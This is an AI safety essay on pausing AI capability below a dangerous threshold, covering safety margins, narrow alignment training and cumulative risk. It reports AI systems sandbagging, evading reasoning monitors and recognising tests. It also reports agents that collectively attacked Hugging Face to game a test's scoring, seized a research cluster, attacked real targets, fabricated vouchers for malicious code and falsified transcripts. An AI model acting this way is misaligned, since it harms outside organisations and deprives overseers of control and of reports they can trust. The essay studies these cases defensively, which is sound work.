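OpenAI had run into the same problem in July, as it explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on the games although it had solved open problems in mathematics. Its scores tripled when OpenAI switched on the same two memory features. Sol then finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI investigated because the low scores were hard to believe. Testers may never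 look into a score that is too low but plausible.

More testing does not average this error out, because it is always in the same direction. A project should therefore have a separate team try to beat each measured score, and lower its stopping level by the amount of capability it thinks the team might still have missed. A better harness invented during the hold could also make the model more capable without further training.

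### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about its test environment. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. TheZvi, who quotes the finding, thinks the earlier model often noticed tests without mentioning it, and he expects later models to notice every time unless OpenAI changes course.

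This matters most for tests of behaviour, because a system that behaves well when it knows people are watching may behave differently when it thinks they are not. Tests of ability are less vulnerable, since knowing about a test does not make a system more capable, but they underestimate a system that does badly on purpose.

Deliberate underperformance can mislead a project only if the system recognises the test, has some reason to score low, and hides what it is doing. The reason could be a goal of its own, such as to keep the project from restricting or replacing it after a high score. It could also be a harmless learned habit of avoiding dangerous subjects, in which case testers may mistake the system's reluctance for inability.

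Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had AI systems review GPT-5's reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR also asked OpenAI to fill in a checklist about whether anything might make the results misleading.

That method has since become weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when told to, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. A project can add checks that do not depend on the reasoning. It can briefly train a copy on the tested skill and see whether the score jumps. It can also look for odd combinations of scores, such as a system that is excellent at finding software flaws but strangely bad at exploiting them.

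METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and concealing things, because OpenAI would probably also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Seeing less misbehaviour in its tests as it nears the threshold is therefore not a good reason for a project to shrink its margin.

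### Jumps and uneven skills

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated company network that it built as its hardest hacking test. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, the network had no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Sol scored only four points below Astra on Epoch's index, a gap of about three and a half months of progress.

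Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no human defenders, that AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI described the results as a minimum, saying that larger budgets, better software around the models or human guidance could all improve them.

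Steady improvement can look like a jump when a task has many steps and one failure ruins the attempt. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about once in 800 tries. At 98% per step, it succeeds more than half the time. The jump appears partly because testers score only complete attacks, but escaping from a data centre would also take many steps, so the danger could appear just as suddenly. Testers get an earlier warning if they record how reliably a model performs each step.

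An overall score can also hide how well an AI performs at the skill that matters. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents, working without help, succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability* (2026). AI benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because a point does not always stand for the same gain in ability, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. If he is right, an eight-point margin might cover a small gain in the dangerous skill or a very large one. The project can use the index to plan its pace, but it should decide when to stop mainly by testing for the specific skills it fears.

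Benchmarks can also make a system look stronger than it is. In the company data that Naam uses, AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Epoch's index implies time horizons 33 and 41 times as long. By Naam's rule of thumb, a 33-fold error equals about 25 index points. At the usual pace of progress, a project that defined its threshold as a time horizon in real work but measured its systems with benchmarks would stop almost two years too early.

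### Turning the errors into a margin

A project can set its margin in five steps:

1. It estimates the threshold as a range.
2. It estimates its own systems' level after its best attempt at elicitation, also as a range.
3. It chooses the chance of overshoot that it will accept.
4. It calculates the margin from the width of the two ranges and that chance.
5. It trains in small steps, tests after each one, and then repeats the estimates.

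The ranges should be wider than experts first suggest. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. In March, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By then, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. AISI's prediction about its network was also too conservative.

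Suppose the best estimate of the threshold is 180 on Epoch's index, with a standard error of 4 points, and the standard error of the system's own level is 3. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the distance between them is

√(4² + 3²) = 5 points.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the true distance falls more than 1.645 standard errors short of the estimate only 5% of the time. Limiting the chance of overshoot to 5% therefore requires a margin of 1.645 × 5 = 8.2 points, so the project should stop at about 172. The hold at 178 in the earlier example leaves a margin of only 2 points and a 34% chance of overshoot.

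| Standard error | Margin for a 20% chance of overshoot | Margin for 5% | Margin for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 points | 4.2 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| 10 points | 8.4 | 16.4 | 23.3 |

With a standard error of 10 and a 5% limit, the project should have stopped at about 164, and it is already at 166. All of these margins may be too small, because bell curves understate how often people are badly wrong. They also leave out hidden ability, which has to be subtracted separately. If the project thinks its testers may have missed 3 points, the stopping level falls from 172 to 169.

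At 14 or 15 points a year, a margin of 8.2 points is six and a half to seven months of progress. At the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, it is less than four months. Estimates of the pace also change quickly. Infobae reports that an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. A project should therefore fix its margin in points and convert it to months using the latest measured pace.

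### Small steps with tests in between

Suppose the project in the example climbs two points at a time from 166, and that its tests would reveal a crossing. The next table gives the chance that each step crosses the threshold if none of the earlier ones did.

| Step | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| 166 to 168 | 0.6% |
| 168 to 170 | 1.5% |
| 170 to 172 | 3.3% |
| 172 to 174 | 6.4% |
| 174 to 176 | 10.9% |
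| 176 to 178 | 16.8% |

Small steps limit how far past the threshold the project can get before it finds out, though they do not lower the total chance of crossing it on the way to a given level. If the project went from 166 to 178 in one training run, its new system might be ten points too capable, and the project would have no experience with systems in between.

Developers cannot control exactly how capable a new model turns out to be, so a project should start a training run only if the highest plausible result is still below the level at which it plans to stop. As the project gets closer to that level, the increase in capability from each run has to be smaller.

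The closest thing to a precedent is METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After testing GPT-5, METR had judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous. To check whether the new model counted as incremental, it looked at the model's estimated time horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, and at whether its architecture, training incentives or access to the outside world had changed in ways that mattered for risk. A model that scores only one point higher but reasons in a form people cannot read would not count as incremental by this standard.

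Good tests take a long time to build, as AISI's five months show. A project without rivals can refuse to train the next model until it has tests that the current one still fails, a rule that a company in a race would find very hard to keep.

### Stopping too high or too low

A calculation with partly invented numbers can weigh the risk of stopping too high against the research lost by stopping too low.

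In this example, the research speedup rises steadily from 1.5 at 166 to 4 at 178, in line with the earlier middle estimates. The project holds for ten years, and people can trust half of the work at every level. As before, the transition risk starts at 50% and halves with every 10 units of progress. The estimated threshold is 180, with a standard error of 5. The calculation leaves out the standing risk below the threshold.

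| Level of the hold | Speedup | Chance of overshoot | Chance of coming through if every overshoot is catastrophic | If half are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 1.5 | 0.3% | 70% | 70% |
| 171 | 2.3 | 3.6% | 74% | 76% |
| 174 | 2.9 | 12% | 72% | 77% |
| 178 | 4.0 | 34% | 57% | 72% |

If every overshoot ends in catastrophe, the best level is 171, which leaves a margin of 9 points. Stopping seven points above 171 cuts the chance of success from 74% to 57%, while stopping seven points below cuts it only to 68%. An unsure project should therefore choose the lower level.

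The best level depends on what share of overshoots are catastrophic. It is 174 if half are and 177 if only a quarter are. A system above the threshold could cause a catastrophe, but people might notice and shut it down first. Testing each new model in isolation before adding it to the workforce improves their chances of noticing in time.

The calculation leaves out risks on both sides. felipecalerof warns that staying close to dangerous capability gives thieves more time to steal the models, while Carlsmith worries that badly calibrated restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

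Better measurement makes both mistakes less likely. If the project halved its standard error from 5 points to 2.5, it could hold at 176 instead of 172 with the same 5% chance of overshoot. The research speedup would rise from about 2.4 to 3.4, so each later year of the hold would produce nearly 40% more alignment research. A project with years available could reasonably use some of them to build better tests before making its AI more capable.

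## Improving alignment-useful skills while general capability stays fixed

A project that holds at 172 could make its system better at alignment research while keeping its general capability fixed. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can separate the two well enough. If the project can, it gets more research done each year with a system it can contain. If it can't, the system's general capability rises towards the threshold while the project believes it is holding still.

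### What a hold freezes

During a hold, the project does not start larger training runs or apply new general training methods to its strongest models, because a method such as more efficient learning from text makes a system better at nearly everything. The project should also stop copies of its AI from learning continuously as they work. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap lists that kind of learning among the ways an AI's abilities could drift and cause failures.

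The project can still run more copies of the AI while each copy's capability stays fixed. If it added enough chips to double the number of copies every year, it would have eight times as many AI workers after three years. They would get more done, but they would also be harder to monitor and could do more damage together.

Better tools are a harder case because OpenAI's two memory settings tripled a model's scores without any training. A project that bans only training could miss a gain like that, so it also has to limit measured ability.

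| Change during the hold | Permitted | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | No | Raises it |
| New general training method | No | Raises it |
| More copies | Yes | None for each copy |
| Better tools, memory or prompts | After testing | Brings out ability the system already had |
| Training on chosen research tasks | After testing | Hard to predict |
| Alignment training | After testing | Probably small, but a more cooperative system is more useful for everything |

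### Why conceptual research lags

The idea of training on chosen tasks comes largely from Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Greenblatt and Julian Stastny. They call an AI's mix of strengths and weaknesses its capability profile. They want to change this profile so that AI can do all the safety work sooner relative to more dangerous milestones. A system with fewer weak spots could take over that work at a lower level of general capability, where it would be easier to control and less likely to scheme.

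Among AI's weak spots, Greenblatt and his co-writers worry most about conceptual research, such as working out what could go wrong with a new kind of system or which strategy to follow. If AI stays bad at this, it may have to become extremely good at everything else before it can replace safety researchers. Larsen guesses that AI will be speeding up the labour in AI research 5 to 100 times by the time it reaches Min-H, though he calls this pretty uncertain.

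Companies have little reason to fix AI systems' weakness at philosophy. Customers notice quickly when code fails, but they cannot compare two systems on a philosophical question that takes years to settle. Training also rewards whatever graders like, and AI systems are already good at writing that merely looks like sound philosophy. Greenblatt assumes in one estimate that the speedup of safety research equals the speedup of AI research raised to the power of 0.6. When AI research labour goes 3 times as fast, safety research goes 1.9 times as fast, and when it goes 15 times as fast, safety research goes 5.1 times as fast.

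Some of the lag may come from poor elicitation. A system may be able to find the flaw in an argument but give a merely plausible answer instead, because that was enough during training. Greenblatt and Stastny think the distinction between lacking a skill and failing to use it is often unclear, and that a project could use methods that work in either case.

### Training a skill that is hard to score

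One approach is to train on tasks that require the same kind of judgement as alignment work but have answers people can check later. Examples include forecasting, games in which the player doesn't know how the world works, and some kinds of research taste. The roadmap suggests having AI design a rocket without any feedback from tests, after which people would launch the rocket to grade the design.

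A project could also pay experts to grade conceptual work directly. This is slow and expensive, so Greenblatt and Stastny would get as much use as possible out of each judgement, for example by generating variations on the graded examples. They also suggest training on many different subjects, measuring which ones improve conceptual research, and then training much more on those.

Training on expert grades may teach a system to please experts rather than do good work. To test this, the project could train one copy with weak graders and have much better graders assess it. If they also rate its work highly, the copy has probably learned more than how to exploit its graders' blind spots. If they rate it much lower than the weak graders did, the project should expect a system trained by its best graders to produce work that is similarly worse than it looks on questions that nobody can grade.

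### Testing for ideas that were never published

Greenblatt and Stastny propose testing whether a system can reproduce or improve on unpublished research. A system that has never seen the results cannot simply recite them. They mention two organizations that have such research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies the worst outcomes of advanced AI. Some of this work plausibly resembles the research that is hardest to check.

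A project could create more tests of this kind by withholding published ideas. It could remove a branch of physics from the training data, or train a model only on text written before a certain year, and see whether the model rediscovers the missing ideas. The roadmap suggests giving an AI the knowledge available in 2005 and asking for ideas about AI strategy that make sense in retrospect.

These tests have weaknesses. A project can use each secret result only a few times before its training methods start to fit the test. Graders may mark down an answer that is better than the one they know. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has said that its own efforts failed, so a system that reproduces them has shown skill at theory but may still be unable to solve alignment. In physics, people know which ideas turned out to be right, but skill in physics may not carry over to alignment.

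The project would need inexpensive tests, such as automatically comparing AI answers with human ones, to see whether a training method helps. It would also need experts to assess a long project, but only occasionally because this is expensive. They might need many months to judge work that would have taken people several years. Greenblatt and Stastny expect all this to be "a huge mess" if a company has to do it in a few months, and much easier with a few years, so it is a good use of extra time for a project without rivals.

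### What the project gains

In the earlier example, the research speedup rises from 1.5 at 166 on Epoch's index to 4 at 178, or by about 8.5% per point. Narrow training that makes alignment research 40% faster is therefore worth about four points of general capability. If that training raises general capability by only one point, the project comes out ahead, because it would otherwise need a general model four points stronger to get the same help. If the training raises general capability by four points, the project gains nothing over raising general capability directly.

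Even small leaks from narrow training into general capability matter near the threshold. If the threshold is estimated at 180 with a standard error of 5, a hold at 172 has about a 5% chance of being too high. A leak of two points raises that chance to 12%, and a leak of four points raises it to 21%. A project that expects a two-point leak should start its narrow training at 170 so that it ends at 172.

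### The overlap with AI research

The main objection is that the same weaknesses hold back both alignment research and AI research: AI systems judge evidence badly, reason poorly about messy questions and become unreliable without a right answer to aim for. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned their best ideas too early, a habit that would hurt an agent trying to build a stronger model just as much. Training it away may remove one of the last obstacles to automating AI development.

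One critic of this kind of training adds that the method could work for other skills even if the improved skill did not carry over to them. Telling a model to think step by step looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, but it worked on many kinds of problem and helped inspire reasoning models. A project might find a way to train good philosophical judgement and discover that the same method works for chip design or hacking. Even if the project never used the method that way during the hold, it would still have it when the hold ended, and so would anyone who stole it.

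The critic also worries that faster AI progress leaves less time for work that AI cannot speed up, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify a treaty. This matters less to a project that can keep its methods secret and its general capability frozen than it does under an agreement like Plan A, which requires companies to publish how they train their systems. Every participant would learn those methods, and so would anyone running a hidden project.

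Greenblatt and Stastny write that some general acceleration may be unavoidable when training alignment-useful skills, and the roadmap classes this training as capabilities research that a project should pursue "only with care". They still favour it because AI will need these skills before a handoff anyway, and training them directly may let a project stop at a lower level of general capability.

The critic doubts that missing skill will be what delays a handoff, because people also have to trust the AI, and current systems still flatter users and sometimes ignore their developers' rules. On this view, research skill will probably improve as systems grow, so safety researchers should work on trustworthiness, which contributes less to general capabilities. This argument is strong in a race but weaker during a hold. If the project trains no larger models, the missing skill won't come from growth,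 and the project may have to train it deliberately or do without it.

Better conceptual reasoning could also make a system less trustworthy. A system may have goals that conflict with its developers' without realizing it, and being better able to reflect on its own aims might lead it to notice. Others expect scheming to depend more on the ability to hide thoughts from monitors, which philosophical training would improve only a little. Better conceptual reasoning will also help less if people plan to check every result and never hand the research over to AI, because their reading speed will limit progress.

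### How far narrow training spreads

The evidence is mixed on whether training can improve alignment-useful skills without raising general capability. Training a model on logic puzzles has improved its scores on unrelated mathematics benchmarks. Greenblatt and Stastny also expect that by the time a handoff is possible, training on one kind of task will carry over substantially to others.

Companies have trained their systems heavily on programming without making them good researchers. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two papers but chose its research directions badly. OpenAI's agents are far better at monitoring training runs than at launching them, even though both tasks are part of the same job.

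These results are consistent if more general skills transfer more widely. Careful reasoning is part of almost every task, so improving it helps almost everywhere, while knowing how to debug a chip cluster helps mostly with chip clusters. If so, conceptual research is a bad candidate for narrow improvement, since it consists mostly of general reasoning. Mathematical proof for a particular alignment theory would be a better candidate. Greenblatt and Stastny think a project might train a skill like that far beyond human level without adding as much risk. But Amdahl's law limits the benefit. If proofs make up a fifth of the research, doing them instantly makes the research as a whole only 1.25 times as fast.

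The critic would change their mind if someone improved a narrow skill in a language model with a method that did not work for other skills. A project in a hold could look for such cases on small models, where it would be harmless if the gains spread to other skills more than expected.

### Removing the goals or the knowledge

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose separating research ability from agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but not act. One part would form theories to explain data, another would answer questions using those theories, and both would track their uncertainty. People could use it to speed up research, including safety research. It could also serve as a guardrail by assessing an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent takes them.

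A system without goals would have no reason to sabotage alignment research or hide its abilities, which would remove much of the danger of a hold. But alignment skills would still overlap with capability skills, because a system that understands how AI works could also explain how to build a stronger one. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

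The proposal is a design with arguments for it, so its usefulness for research is not yet known. Today's agents help most with writing code and running experiments, which a system that only answers questions would leave to people or other AI. Such a system would have to be good at choosing questions and judging results, where current systems are weakest. A project already holding just below dangerous capability would also have to train it as a new model and could not be sure how capable it would turn out to be.

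The project could also withhold dangerous subjects from the training data. A model that has read nothing about making pathogens or attacking networks would have to learn about them elsewhere before it could help with either. This should work best when the danger depends on specific facts and worst for defeating oversight, the ability most likely to limit a well-guarded project. Defeating oversight depends mostly on general reasoning and on knowing how monitoring works, which an alignment researcher also has to know.

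A model can also pick up the missing subject from documents it reads on the job, or from its own experiments. A project that trains its systems to rediscover withheld ideas, as in the tests described earlier, is also training them to overcome this safeguard. It could still withhold facts that reasoning alone cannot supply, such as laboratory results, but not ideas that a clever reader could work out.

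### Setting a limit on general gains

Nobody can predict how much a given kind of narrow training will improve other skills, so the project has to measure the effect. Before training, it could save a copy of the system and test the system on subjects the training won't cover, such as hacking, mathematics and learning an unfamiliar game. It could then set a limit on general improvement, say two points on Epoch's index, and train one isolated copy at a time. Other copies would get the new training only if the isolated one stayed within the limit.

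The limit has to apply to the total gain over the whole hold. Ten rounds of training that add 0.4 points each would look harmless individually, but together they would add four. The project should compare every new version with the original copy, not the previous version. Gains from better tools should count against the same limit, since a system that gains two points from a new memory feature is as dangerous as one that gains them from training.

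Measurement error reduces the measured gain a project can accept. If a test shows a gain of 0.5 points with a standard error of 1, the true gain could be as high as 0.5 + 1.645 ≈ 2.1 points at the one-sided 95% level. A project with a two-point limit would have to stop. More precise tests would let it do more narrow training at the same risk.

The people running the training should not grade the tests, because they will want to continue. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that developers are biased towards making systems more capable and may use safety as an excuse. Narrow training for alignment research would be easy to use this way.

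Some signs of a leak would not show up in an overall score:

- The system learns new skills from fewer examples. Greenblatt and Stastny suspect that an AI that learned as efficiently as top human experts could quickly become far better than people, because it can practise on much more data.
- AI research speeds up as much as it would have in an ordinary climb. Under Greenblatt's 0.6 rule, doubling the speed of AI research goes with making alignment research 1.5 times as fast. If the project's narrow training produces the same combination, it has improved the system generally.
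- Monitors catch fewer planted acts of sabotage than they did when the hold began.
- A small model trained from scratch on a fixed number of chips keeps scoring higher as the project adds the methods it has discovered. This shows how much unused potential is building up for the first large training run after the hold.

If the isolated copy exceeds the limit, the project can delete it and go back to the saved one. That might waste several months of work, so a company in a race would be tempted to keep the copy. The project would also have to restrict access to the training recipe, because its staff would still know how they trained the deleted copy.

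## Keeping the cumulative risk of a long hold within a budget

A project that holds its systems near the dangerous level accepts some standing risk every year, and small yearly risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe is r in each year and the years are independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

| Yearly risk | Total after 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years until the total reaches 5% |
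|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 51 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 18% | 5.1 |
| 3% | 8.7% | 26% | 46% | 1.7 |

A project can also set a risk budget, the total risk it will accept over the whole hold, and work out the yearly risk that fits within it. A budget of 5% allows 1.7% a year for three years but only 0.5% a year for ten. The budget has to cover all the dangers of the hold together. Seven dangers with a yearly chance of 0.1% each look negligible one at a time, but over ten years they add up to 6.8%.

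The formula assumes that the annual risk stays the same. If it starts at 1% and grows by a fifth every year, the ten-year total is 23%. If it shrinks by a fifth every year, the total is 4.4%.

### When the years are not independent

Some dangers come from a fixed property of the system that nobody knows about. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system has a hidden flaw which carries a 10% risk of catastrophe every year, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The risk in the first year is 10% × 10% = 1%, as in the middle row of the table. Over ten years it is

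10% × (1 − 0.9^10) = 10% × 65% = 6.5%.

This is less than 9.6%, but quiet years do little to show which kind of system the project has. Even a flawed system gets through five years without a catastrophe 59% of the time. After five quiet years, the chance that the system is flawed has fallen only from 10% to

(10% × 59%) / (10% × 59% + 90%) ≈ 6%.

The staff will probably feel much safer than that.

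If all the risk comes from chance failures that could happen in any year, the project can reduce it only by improving its safeguards or shortening the hold. If the risk comes instead from a hidden flaw, the project can also test for the flaw before the hold begins. A test that catches 80% of flawed systems would cut the ten-year risk from 6.5% to about 1.4% for a system that passes.

Failures can also be linked within a single year. Two monitors that each miss 10% of sabotage would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. If both are copies of the same model, they may share blind spots and together miss nearly 10%. The thousands of copies that do the research may also fail in the same ways as one another.

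### Where the risk comes from

| Danger | Effect of a longer hold | Effect of more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Systems acting outside their authority | Falls as staff fix weaknesses, but rises if the systems get better tools | Rises, perhaps faster than the number of copies if they cooperate |
| Theft of the model | Rises, because thieves have longer to try | Rises if the copies run at more sites |
| Misuse by insiders | Rises as more people gain access | Rises if more copies need more staff |
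| Quiet sabotage of safety research | Builds up, because later work relies on earlier results | Rises as people check a smaller share of the work |
| Human error | Falls with practice, then may rise as work becomes routine | Rises with the complexity of the operation |
| Staff growing used to warnings | Rises with every false alarm | Rises with the number of alerts |
| Dependence on the systems | Rises as people lose the skills to work without them | Rises |

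Sabotage of safety research does its damage later than the other risks. A project could finish a hold without recording a single incident, then rely on corrupted research when it moves on to far stronger systems. The sabotage would therefore add to the transition risk, and a count of incidents during the hold would not include it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that alignment takes so long partly because some failures may stay hidden until it is too late to fix them.

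AI is more tempting to steal than most dangerous technologies. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an account of an online conversation, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs points out that an AI system benefits its owner even if the owner keeps it secret, whereas a country usually has to reveal a nuclear weapon to gain anything from it. The contributor doubts that a ban on training new systems could last more than three or four years without cheating, and fears that a long pause would give AI systems a reason to treat people as opponents. These are informal guesses, but if a long pause does have that effect, the danger in the first row of the table would grow with time.

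There is little public evidence about insiders. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven, and it concerns conversations rather than models.

Dependence on the AI systems makes the other dangers worse. If the systems write most of the project's code and run its monitoring, switching them off after a warning stops nearly all the work, so managers will be slower to do it.

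### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents made contact anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

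The copies did not fail independently. Agents with different tasks divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. A few refused to take part. One agent recognised that attacking an outside company was wrong, paused, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the run was allowed to continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing. It found the agents only after a security alert on 19 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs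 and did not act on others. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the access open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data and carried on after recognising that the target was real. Harmful code that Claude Mythos 5 put online ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. A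 newer internal model stopped on its own once it realised its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to see what its test systems could do at full strength. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, 10 of which included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

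An OpenAI model also got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the model accessed non-public statistics on 18 June, and that OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September. OpenAI says the model did not access personal health records. At a parliamentary hearing, an OpenAI executive agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents and is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

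| Incident | Extent | Time before the operator understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 700 agents, out of tens of thousands running | Nine days from the start of the attack, and about eight weeks from the first signs |
| Anthropic's tests | 6 of 141,006 runs | About three months for the earliest |
| AISI's tests | 10 of 122 runs | About three days |
| Medicare portal | Number of runs not public | At least six weeks |

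The delays matter for a hold because a catastrophe might not take weeks. Any count of incidents may also be too low, since the operators found several of these cases only because the Hugging Face attack made them look. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### From incidents to a yearly risk

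These cases leave little doubt that systems well below the most feared level of capability already exceed their authority. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 162 on Epoch's index, four points below where the project in the earlier example starts. A project holding at 172 should expect such behaviour and plan for it.

Estimating a yearly chance of catastrophe from them is much harder. It requires multiplying the number of runs the project carries out in a year by the fraction that go beyond their authority, and then by the fraction of those that end in catastrophe.

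The second number varies widely. Anthropic's rate was about 1 in 23,500 runs and AISI's was 1 in 12, but they used different tests and models. In AISI's tests, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went beyond their authority, compared with one of the 35 with Sol. Safeguards matter even more. OpenAI found that the rate at which a model attacked the test infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT.

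Nobody has measured the third number, the share of incidents that end in catastrophe, because none of these incidents came close to one. Suppose a project does a million runs a year and wants to keep its standing risk below 1%. At Anthropic's rate it would have about 43 incidents a year, and it would have to keep the share that end in catastrophe below 1 in 4,300. At AISI's rate it would have 82,000 incidents, and the limit would be 1 in 8.2 million. We can't tell from anything that happened in 2026 whether a real hold would meet either limit.

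A project would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to show from its record alone, with 95% confidence, that its yearly risk was below 1%.

Some people think the incidents show little about the systems' goals. One commentator quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* compares the tests to locking a violent drunk in a liquor store, and says that in ordinary use the same models avoid situations that would lead them to misbehave. OpenAI's hundredfold difference partly supports this view, and Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own.

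However, a hold might recreate the conditions of the tests. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the Hugging Face incident had never been solved by any of its models. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed. A project trying to solve alignment would let its systems work for days on many problems that nobody has solved and some that may have no solution.

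The incidents were not all independent either. One outside company, Irregular, ran the tests in Anthropic's three cases, and OpenAI has since reported that a mistake in a test environment at Irregular gave OpenAI's models internet access too. A project that relies on one contractor for all its tests could have the same weakness in all of them.

The public record also depends on what companies look for and choose to disclose. In September, OpenAI published six reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which is voluntary. Wijk and colleagues had unusual access but only six days at the company, and there was so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked, though only on a small scale.

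An investigator on the Hugging Face case, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. METR worries that better-behaved models may only have learned to avoid detection, and that concern applies here too.

### Getting more research for the same risk

A project can lower its risk by doing less research, but some measures reduce the risk by more than they reduce the research.

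The simplest way to reduce the risk is to use fewer copies of the AI. If Greenblatt's rule for labour and computing power holds for alignment research, half the copies would still produce 68% of the progress on the same number of chips. If the danger is proportional to the number of copies, the project would take 27% less risk for each unit of research. The reduction could be greater for dangers that arise from cooperation, because a smaller group has fewer discoveries to pool. The reduction would be smaller for theft, since a thief needs only one copy.

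Cutting off outside access would remove the easiest route to harm. In all four cases the systems could reach the internet, though only AISI had intended it. Alignment researchers do not need live access for most of their work, since staff can bring copies of papers and software into the closed data centre.

The Hugging Face case shows that an operator can believe a system is isolated when it is not. OpenAI now plans to use its own models to test its barriers continuously. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable. A hold helps because the systems' general ability stays about the same while staff repair the barriers.

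The project can also keep its ordinary safeguards on. Testers remove them to find out what a model can do, but most research doesn't require that. The few tests that do could take place in short sessions, with people watching and the model disconnected from other systems.

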